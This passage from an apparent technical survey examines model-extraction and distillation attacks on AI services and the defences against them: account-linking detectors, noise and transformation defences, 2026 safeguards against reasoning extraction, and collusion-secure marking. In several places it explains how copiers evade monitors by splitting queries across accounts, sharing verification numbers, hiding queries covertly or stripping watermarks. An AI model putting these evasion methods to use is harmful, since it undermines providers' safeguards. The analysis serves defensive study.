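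Khilar's experiments use public chat logs, and a copier could train on the answers in such logs without opening an account.

The copier's own data can also make a large difference. In *D-ADD*, an extension of their earlier account-based detector, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) copied a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The copy was right 49% of the time when trained on the classifier's answers to 50,000 photographs from a related collection, and 62% of the time when they added 5,000 photographs like those in the original's training data. A copier who already had those 5,000 photographs and their correct labels wouldn't need to send them. The provider's surrogate, trained only on the recorded queries, might then be about 12 points less accurate than the real copy.

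### What single-account detectors concede

Group scores matter more because detectors that judge each account alone may miss an attack divided among many accounts. Juuti and colleagues state that an attacker with enough clients can circumvent their detector, PRADA, which starts to analyse a client only after about 100 queries. Mei and colleagues acknowledge the same threat to their own system.

Like its earlier version, Mei and colleagues' detector checks only a window of an account's latest queries. In the current version, the window holds at most 64. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a window of 16, the team set the detector to accept 95% of honest queries, and it accepted only 0.03% of the copier's. PRADA, set the same way, accepted 95.5% of the copier's queries.

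The team argues that the short window makes splitting queries difficult because a copier would need thousands of accounts. It cites 6 million queries for an attack that uses existing photographs and 20 million for attacks that generate their own images. At 64 queries per account, those totals would take about 94,000 and 312,500 accounts.

But in the team's experiments, the attack that used existing photographs needed only 15,620 to 60,000 queries. With 50,000, it produced a CIFAR-10 copy that was right 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the original. Those 50,000 queries would fill one 64-query window for each of 782 accounts, or one 16-query window for each of 3,125. Anthropic's February report described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so a large operator could control either number. The team reports no results for an attack divided among accounts.

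A shorter window would force a copier to use more accounts but give the detector less evidence about each one. Even with a window of 512, the scores of honest and malicious queries overlapped considerably for the classifier with 100 categories. The team reduced the overlap by moving each query's feature vector towards the averages of the classes it resembled. With a window of 32, this cut the share of the copier's queries that the detector accepted from over 30% to under 5%.

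### Copiers who know about the monitor

Simulations usually follow published attacks, but a real copier may choose queries that keep the score low. Juuti and colleagues estimated that to evade PRADA, a copier who knew everything about it, including the secret threshold, would have to add three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself needed. They consider this a lower limit because they adjusted the distances between queries directly instead of finding images that would produce those distances.

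The relation between group score and fidelity found in simulations may not hold for queries chosen to break it. The provider should therefore have testers who know how the monitor works try to beat it, and should record the highest fidelity they reach at each score.

### A proof about monitors that only watch

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, proved that a copier can, under certain assumptions, learn from queries that no efficient monitor can tell from random ones. They cite the monitors by Kesarwani's and Juuti's teams as examples of the type of defence this would get around. The monitor in the proof already sees every query and answer, so linking all of a group's accounts would not help.

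The proof relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone has a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits. Each example consists of a random string $a$ and a single bit

$$b=a\cdot s+e \pmod 2$$

where $a\cdot s$ counts the positions in which both strings have a 1, and $e$ is usually 0 but sometimes 1. Without these errors, anyone could recover $s$ from slightly more than $n$ examples by solving linear equations, much as in the attack on logistic regression. With them, nobody knows an efficient method. The copier uses such a problem to disguise each query as a random string, and keeps the secret needed to interpret the answers.

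To define what the monitor can't learn, Canetti and Karchmer compare the real record $V$ with an imitation $V'$, made only from random inputs and the model's answers to them. For every efficient test $D$ that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[D(V)=1]-\Pr[D(V')=1]\big|$$

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$.

This limits what the provider can learn from its own surrogate. The provider can measure the surrogate's fidelity because it has the original. If the provider's training method did noticeably better on the copier's record than on random examples, that difference would distinguish $V$ from $V'$, which the proof rules out. The surrogate's fidelity would still be a valid lower limit, but it could be far below the real copy's. Upper limits that count bits remain valid, because the record contains the information and the only obstacle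 is the computation needed to extract it.

The result for decision trees depends on several premises, not all of which fit a real service:

| Premise | What the proof assumes | How a real service compares |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's computing power | Polynomial time | Any practical monitor meets this |
| Hardness | Solving the parity problem takes far more than polynomial time | Widely believed but unproven |
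| Inputs | Strings of bits, all equally likely | Customers send photographs, records or text |
| Model | Any yes-or-no function of the bits | Many models have more classes or return text |
| Copy | About as good as the best decision tree of polynomial size | A tree may be a poor copy of a neural network |
| Random examples | Not enough to learn the model efficiently | Often enough for a good copy |
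| Monitor's role | Only observes | A provider can also refuse or change answers |

Canetti and Karchmer also give versions for noisy parity functions and for finding certain simple patterns in a function, but none for copying a language model. The guarantees describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't show how well a copier could hide when extracting a particular tree, such as one with 14 features.

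The premise about inputs matters in practice because the copier's queries look like random strings, which would stand out on a service that normally receives photographs or text. A provider could notice them without working out what the copier had learned. The detector in *FDINet*, for example, flagged at least 97% of batches of generated pictures.

The proof also does not protect a copier when random examples are enough to learn the model, because the provider can then learn it from the record too. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that this restriction is unavoidable in Canetti and Karchmer's framework. Many successful copies of image classifiers were trained on ordinary pictures, so the proof gives little reason to distrust a surrogate's score for such models.

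In a second set of results, Canetti and Karchmer consider an intermediary that both watches and changes the answers. A copier with some reliable examples can detect changes that would spoil the copy, but can then only give up.

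## Acting on a group's score: defences and their costs

When a group's score is high, the provider can make the accounts share one query allowance, charge them more, make their answers less useful for training, refuse some of their requests, or close them. The right choice depends on how sure the provider is that the accounts belong together and how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose a response prevents a loss of $B$ if the accounts are colluding and does harm $H$ if they aren't. If $p$ is the probability that they are colluding, the response does more good than harm when

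$$pB>(1-p)H,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

A 20% probability of collusion is enough to act if the harm is a quarter of the benefit, but the provider needs 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit. In the earlier example with 10,000 accounts, four independent signals only brought the odds of collusion to about even, which might justify a shared allowance but not a ban.

### One allowance for linked accounts

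The mildest response is to apply the existing limits to the group as a whole. The 26 accounts that could collect 26,000 answers in a day under separate limits would then need 26 days, as a single account would.

Wrongly linking two unrelated, honest customers makes them share one query allowance. If one sends 800 queries a day and the other sends 600, a joint limit of 1,000 delays 400 queries every day. Neither customer can tell what went wrong, because neither knows about the other.

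The provider can reduce the harm to innocent users by limiting what the group learns instead of how much it sends. Students who all send the same homework problems would use little of a joint limit on coverage. Two strangers who work on different subjects would still use up that limit faster than either would alone.

### What another account costs

A provider can also make further answers harder to get as coverage grows. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways the provider could do this: charging money, delaying answers, making the user reserve disk space, or requiring computing work like the puzzles of Dziedzic and colleagues. If the provider bases these demands on a group's joint coverage, a customer wrongly linked to the group faces higher demands because of what a stranger has explored. If the provider charged money, it can at least refund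 the customer once it discovers the mistake.

An operator can escape a higher price by opening new accounts that the provider fails to link to the old ones. The defence is therefore limited by the cost of another account, which is often lower than it looks. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) studies services that require a resource for each account, such as a verified phone number. If several accounts can share one number, the operator pays for it only once.

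Let $K$ be the price of a number, $m$ the number of accounts it can verify, and $c$ the cost of an account that can't be shared, such as the labour of registering it. The cheapest way to open $g$ accounts then costs

$$C_{\text{separate}}=g(K+c),\qquad C_{\text{shared}}=K\left\lceil\frac{g}{m}\right\rceil+gc$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If a number costs $1 and verifies five accounts, and each account costs a further 10 cents, 100 accounts cost $110 with separate numbers but only $30 with shared ones. The first account costs $1.10, the next four cost 10 cents each, and the sixth costs $1.10 again.

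Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that estimating the operator's cost account by account overstates it by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an earlier measurement of phone-verified Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers shared by five or more accounts.

Making the phone number more expensive mostly hurts honest customers. If its price doubles to $2, a customer with one account pays $2.10 instead of $1.10, while the operator pays 50 cents per account instead of 30. Limiting how many accounts can share a number can work better. Suppose there are also numbers that verify only one account and cost 40 cents. Two of these cost 80 cents, less than one shared number at the original $1, so sharing saves money only with three or more accounts. A cap of two accounts per number therefore removes the saving without changing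 the price of a single account, though a family of five with one phone would need more numbers.

In the same model, raising a cap makes an attack cheaper. Tor, a network that hides where its users' traffic comes from, raised its limit on relays (the volunteer servers that carry the traffic) from two to eight per network address. According to Maleki and colleagues, this cut the modelled cost of controlling a quarter of the directories for Tor's hidden services by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive addresses are compared with relays.

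Cheap accounts help someone copy a model only if each account has its own query allowance. If the provider allows 1,000 queries a day per phone number or payment card, opening more accounts on the same card doesn't provide more queries. But a company that pays for 50 employees with one card would need an exception, and someone running colluding accounts could request one too.

The model also leaves out the reuse of phone numbers. An operator who verifies a new account with a banned account's number pays even less than the formula's estimate. The provider can block the number as well as the account, but phone companies reassign old numbers, so the next owner would be blocked too.

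Raising $c$, the part that can't be shared, affects every account equally. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes operators most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students and founders have to pass the same checks.

### Answers that get worse as coverage grows

B4B protects encoders, models that turn an input such as a photograph into a long list of numbers called a representation. Customers use these representations to train small models for their own tasks. An honest customer usually has one task, so their representations fill only a small part of the space of possible representations, while someone copying the encoder needs examples from all over that space.

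B4B sorts the representations into buckets, so that similar ones usually land in the same bucket, and tracks the share $E$ of buckets that each account has filled. It then adds random noise to the account's answers, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,E/\beta}-1\right)$$

The provider chooses a coverage level $\beta$, the noise $\alpha$ that an account gets on reaching it, and a small number $\lambda$ that keeps the noise curve flat at low coverage. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.9$ and $\lambda=10^{-6}$, the noise is 0.0001 at 30% coverage, 0.01 at 60% and 1 at 90%.

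The steep curve keeps noise low for ordinary customers, but it also greatly increases the noise for customers who are wrongly linked. Three strangers who each cover a different 30% of the buckets would get almost exact answers if the provider treated them separately. If it linked them, each would get about 10,000 times as much noise.

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, apply the same idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by shared authors. Such networks contain communities, clusters of items with many links among themselves. ADAGE tracks the share $\tau$ of communities that an account's queries have reached. If the service returns class probabilities, the defence swaps the predicted class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, with a chance of

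$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta(1-2\tau)}}$$

The tests used $\eta=10$, which gives these values:

| Share of communities reached | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 99.3% |

Two honest customers who each explore a different quarter of the communities would have fewer than one answer in 100 swapped for a randomly chosen class. If the provider linked them, it would swap half of their answers. In a task with three classes, about a third of their answers would then be wrong, because the random choice sometimes picks the original class.

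On a network of research papers with three classes, surrogates built from 226 queries without ADAGE were right 85% to 89% of the time. With ADAGE, they were right 30% to 37% of the time, about as often as guessing. Honest users who stayed within one community got answers whose accuracy was within about four percentage points of the original model's overall accuracy. Repeating every query up to 200 times barely helped the attacker. Even with 2,000 repeats, or about 450,000 queries in total, a surrogate built from representations was about 14 percentage points less accurate than one built without the defence.

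Xu and colleagues also tested a copier who knew the communities and sent most queries to one of them. This copier's surrogate, trained on representations, was right 55% of the time, compared with 87% without the defence. A group could do better by dividing the communities among its accounts. Ten accounts that each reach a different tenth would get nearly clean answers, unless the provider calculated $\tau$ for all ten together.

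Altered answers can harm an honest customer more than a refusal does, because the customer may not notice them. A bank using the service to detect fraud would notice a refusal immediately but might act on wrong answers for months. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence also penalises honest users whose queries vary widely, though they expect few such users.

For language models, *Antidistillation Sampling* offers a similar defence. A speaker presenting the method showed that most of the altered worked solutions looked reasonable but contained odd fragments, such as software codes in a maths problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker also expected that copiers could get around the method with filters. A provider could reserve it for groups with high scores, but a customer wrongly linked to such a group would then have to make sense of these fragments when reading the solutions.

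### Answers that don't fit together

All these responses depend on finding the group, but B4B also has a defence against pooling that does not. It applies a fixed, randomly chosen transformation to the representations each account receives. For example, it may shuffle the numbers in a representation, insert constants at random positions, or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Each account's answers are consistent with each other, but they don't match the answers other accounts get for the same inputs.

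An honest customer loses little, because the customer's own small model can learn from shuffled numbers as easily as from unshuffled ones. When Xu and colleagues tested the same defence, the transformations usually reduced accuracy on honest users' tasks by less than two percentage points. The largest reduction was 4.2 points, although the paper describes every reduction as less than 3%.

A group that wants to pool its representations first has to translate them into a common form. The accounts can send some of the same inputs, compare the answers, and learn a mapping from one form to the other. If each representation has $s$ numbers and the provider uses only affine transformations, the mapping from account 2 to account 1 has the form

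$$r_1=Mr_2+v$$

with $s^2+s$ unknowns. Each shared input gives $s$ equations, so $s+1$ suitable shared inputs are enough if the answers contain no noise. For representations of 1,000 numbers, ten accounts would all have to send the same 1,001 inputs, which adds about 9,000 duplicate queries. This raises the cost of pooling but doesn't prevent it.

Noise makes the mapping less accurate. Dubiński and colleagues report that remapping takes extra queries and computation and still leaves a worse copy. Xu and colleagues measured how the quality of the mapping depends on the number of shared queries. They simulated an attacker who used two accounts and sent between 20% and 100% of the available inputs through both. They trained a small linear model on the shared answers to learn the mapping, then compared account 1's answers to new inputs with account 2's remapped answers.

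For one of the four network designs, the score stayed below 0.2 until the accounts shared more than 80% of the inputs, or about 730. An attacker with one account and no defence needed only 226 queries to make a good copy. The paper calls the score a cosine distance but treats low values as failures, so the score is presumably a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

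The team used representations of only two numbers because these should be the easiest to map. With two numbers, three shared inputs would be enough to recover an exact affine mapping, so the difficulty in the test probably came more from added noise, or from compressing longer representations into two numbers, than from the transformations themselves. The test also doesn't measure how often a surrogate trained on the remapped answers would agree with the original, which is what a copier cares about.

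Sending hundreds of identical inputs through several accounts also exposes the group. Unrelated customers rarely do this, so the duplicates would be good evidence for linking the accounts. A copier could send slightly altered versions instead, but its mapping would be less accurate.

The method suits numerical representations because their individual numbers mean nothing to the customer. Labels do have meaning, so a service that called cats "dogs" for one account and "horses" for another would be useless to both. Text must also keep its meaning. A provider could word its answers differently for each account, but a student model can learn from both wordings without translating one into the other. Xu and colleagues therefore use transformations only for representations, and suggest charging for labels according to how much information each one leaks.

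Wrongly linking accounts does no harm here because every account gets its own transformation. However, a company with several accounts can't combine their data unless the provider gives them all the same transformation, so failing to link them can do harm. This gives the company a reason to declare that the accounts are its own, and the provider can then apply one allowance to them without guessing.

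### Refusals and bans

An honest customer loses one answer when a request is refused, but a ban can stop a business that depends on the service. A ban does much less harm to the copier. In the phone-number example, a replacement account costs 30 cents on average, and the group keeps the answers it already has.

Providers therefore have a reason to close a whole group at once. According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI acts against the entire network of accounts once it has confirmed a violation. The provider needs more than one suspicious request for this, because false alarms add up across a group. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, independently each time. An honest account that sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. For a company with 50 such accounts, the chance is

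$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99.3\%$$

A provider that banned every linked account after one alarm would eventually ban almost all its large customers. It should instead check whether the group has produced many more alarms than an honest group of the same size would. Unrelated accounts linked by mistake could still fail this test if one of them was copying the model, so the provider should also review each account before closing it and let customers appeal.

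### The safeguards of 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported new defences, which mainly protect their models' reasoning. Both closed ways to take encrypted reasoning out of its original setting and get a model to write it out in readable form.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the new methods cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and responds to persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

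Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes limits on moving reasoning. When a customer's software sends encrypted reasoning back, the service checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged. If it has changed, the customer gets an error or can choose to continue without the reasoning. For several models, these limits apply only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. They apply to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

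On four of the newest models, only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes pooling harder, much as B4B's transformations do, and also makes it harder for an operator to continue old transcripts from a new account after a ban. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same organisation on its own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's. If it fails to link two accounts of one honest company, their shared conversations continue without the earlier reasoning, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

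The changes also inconvenience developers who aren't trying to copy the model. Many programs shorten the earlier part of a long conversation or change the available tools midway, and some now need adjusting. Dropping the reasoning avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces, so Anthropic recommends it only as a temporary fix.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for the classifier. If that rate is per request, a customer who sends 50,000 requests a day could still have up to 50 wrongly blocked. Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked queries since 24 September, including some from legitimate users.

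At this error rate, charging for blocked queries adds little to an honest customer's bill, but it makes repeated attempts expensive for a copier. If one attempt in 500 succeeds, the copier pays for 500 queries per success instead of one.

Anthropic also gave up income. According to Clubic, it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

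OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. In these tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDIARIO reports that the attacks came from six models, and that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

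With earlier reasoning, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success on average, compared with about two before. With current reasoning, the number rises from about four to about 110. These figures are averages across the tested attacks, so the best attack may have done better.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs, including data that a model passes to other tools. It also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and its older models can no longer read reasoning from the new ones. As a separate defence, OpenAI looks for coordinated campaigns, which led to the weekly action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts.

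The companies' figures count harvested data and successful attempts, but don't measure how much less a copier learns. If Anthropic's reduction applied evenly to the 16 million exchanges it reported in February, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. Even 160,000 is slightly more than the number of exchanges in the whole campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

The remaining data may also be the most valuable part, because a copier usually learns more from early answers than from later ones. For the photograph classifier in the survey by Duddu and colleagues, cutting the number of answers by 90% lowered the surrogate's fidelity by only about 11 percentage points. Language models may behave differently. But OpenAI's comparison of student models found that visible answers and summaries can be as useful as exact reasoning when the computing budget is small, and most of the new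 safeguards leave answers and summaries available.

Anthropic's figure for the data taken by distillers excludes any campaign it did not detect. Both companies evaluated their own defences, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its protections will work against new techniques.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Better defences at one company may send copiers to another. IBTimes UK cited anonymous sources who said Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences were then looser. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but if it is true, a fall in the data harvested from Claude overstates the fall in what the copiers learned overall.

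Companies can respond by sharing indicators, the technical traces that help others recognise the same operator elsewhere. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing them with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers, and it passed its findings about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels, according to Tom's Hardware. It also worked with outside services that some of the accounts had used to reach its models. It still has to give models hosted by partners the same protection as its own products.

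Companies can use indicators to find accounts, but not to measure how much a group has learned. To measure that, they would have to combine their records, or at least compact summaries of them. If a group queries one model both directly and through a cloud platform, the companies can merge their two coverage lists. They can't do this when the group queries Claude and GPT-6 Astra, because each list describes a different model. A student model can still learn from both, so the companies would have to train one on the combined records to measure its ability.

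Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly links a customer to a campaign, the customer may lose access to several services without learning which company made the error. An indicator can also go out of date, for example when an ordinary customer receives a network address that a copier used months earlier. Companies can limit the damage by attaching a date and a confidence level to each indicator and treating it as a reason to look at an account rather than as proof.

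### Tracing a copy back to its accounts

If prevention fails, a provider may still want to know which accounts supplied the answers used to build a copy of its model. It can mark each account's answers with a different hidden pattern and look for those patterns in the copy. Dubiński and colleagues object that such defences act only after the harm is done, but identifying the accounts could help a provider decide whom to ban or sue.

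Pooling blurs the marks. Suppose an answer record has $L$ places where the provider can choose between two equally good versions, and it chooses according to a random string of bits that differs for each account. A copy of one account's record matches that account's string at every place and a stranger's at about half. If $k$ accounts mix their records at random, each supplies $1/k$ of the places and matches half of the others by chance, so its match is

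$$\frac1k+\frac12\left(1-\frac1k\right)=\frac12+\frac{1}{2k}$$

This is 75% for two accounts and 55% for ten. A stranger's match varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt L)$. For each member to stand out by $z$ standard deviations on average, the provider needs

$$L=z^2k^2$$

places. With $z=5$, ten accounts require 2,500 places and 100 accounts require 250,000. The necessary length grows with the square of the number of colluders.

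Colluders who compare their records can do better than random mixing. Suppose three accounts choose the version that only one of them has wherever their versions differ. All three versions agree at a quarter of the places, so every account matches the chosen version there. At the remaining places, each account matches a third of the time. Each account's overall match rate is therefore $\frac14+\frac34\cdot\frac13=\frac12$, the same as a stranger's, so counting matches no longer identifies anyone.

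Collusion-secure codes are sets of marks that expose at least one colluder whatever mixing strategy the group uses. Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced them in the 1990s. They assumed that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, since they can't see it anywhere else. In 2003, Gábor Tardos published a much shorter code, which gives each place its own secret bias so that one version is often much rarer than the other. The provider then scores each account by how well it matches the copy and gives more weight to matches on rare versions. For up to $k$ colluders and a chance $\varepsilon$ of accusing any particular innocent account, his code needs about

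$$100\,k^2\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

places. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, that is about 140,000 places for ten colluders and 14 million for 100. Later researchers reduced the factor of 100, but Tardos proved that growth with the square of $k$ is unavoidable.

For the 5,380 accounts in the relayed Kimi traffic, the formula gives a code of about 40 billion places. The provider can shorten the code by giving the same mark to all accounts it has linked, so that each linked group counts as one colluder. But if the provider wrongly links a stranger to a copier's accounts, the stranger would carry the copier's mark and might be accused too.

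These codes protect films and documents, where the pirate distributes the marked copy itself. They assume that colluders cannot change a mark where all their versions agree. Someone who copies a language model can break that assumption by rewording every answer before training. The provider also sees only the finished student's output, which reflects both the marked answers and everything else the student has learned.

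*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. Student models trained on watermarked text inherited the pattern, so a provider could detect it in their output. But a copier could remove it, either by rewording the training text with the watermark in mind or by counteracting the pattern when the student generates text. The second method also preserved what the student had learned. These watermarks identified the teacher model. A mark for one account among thousands would probably be even harder to recover, because that account supplies only a small part of the student's training text.
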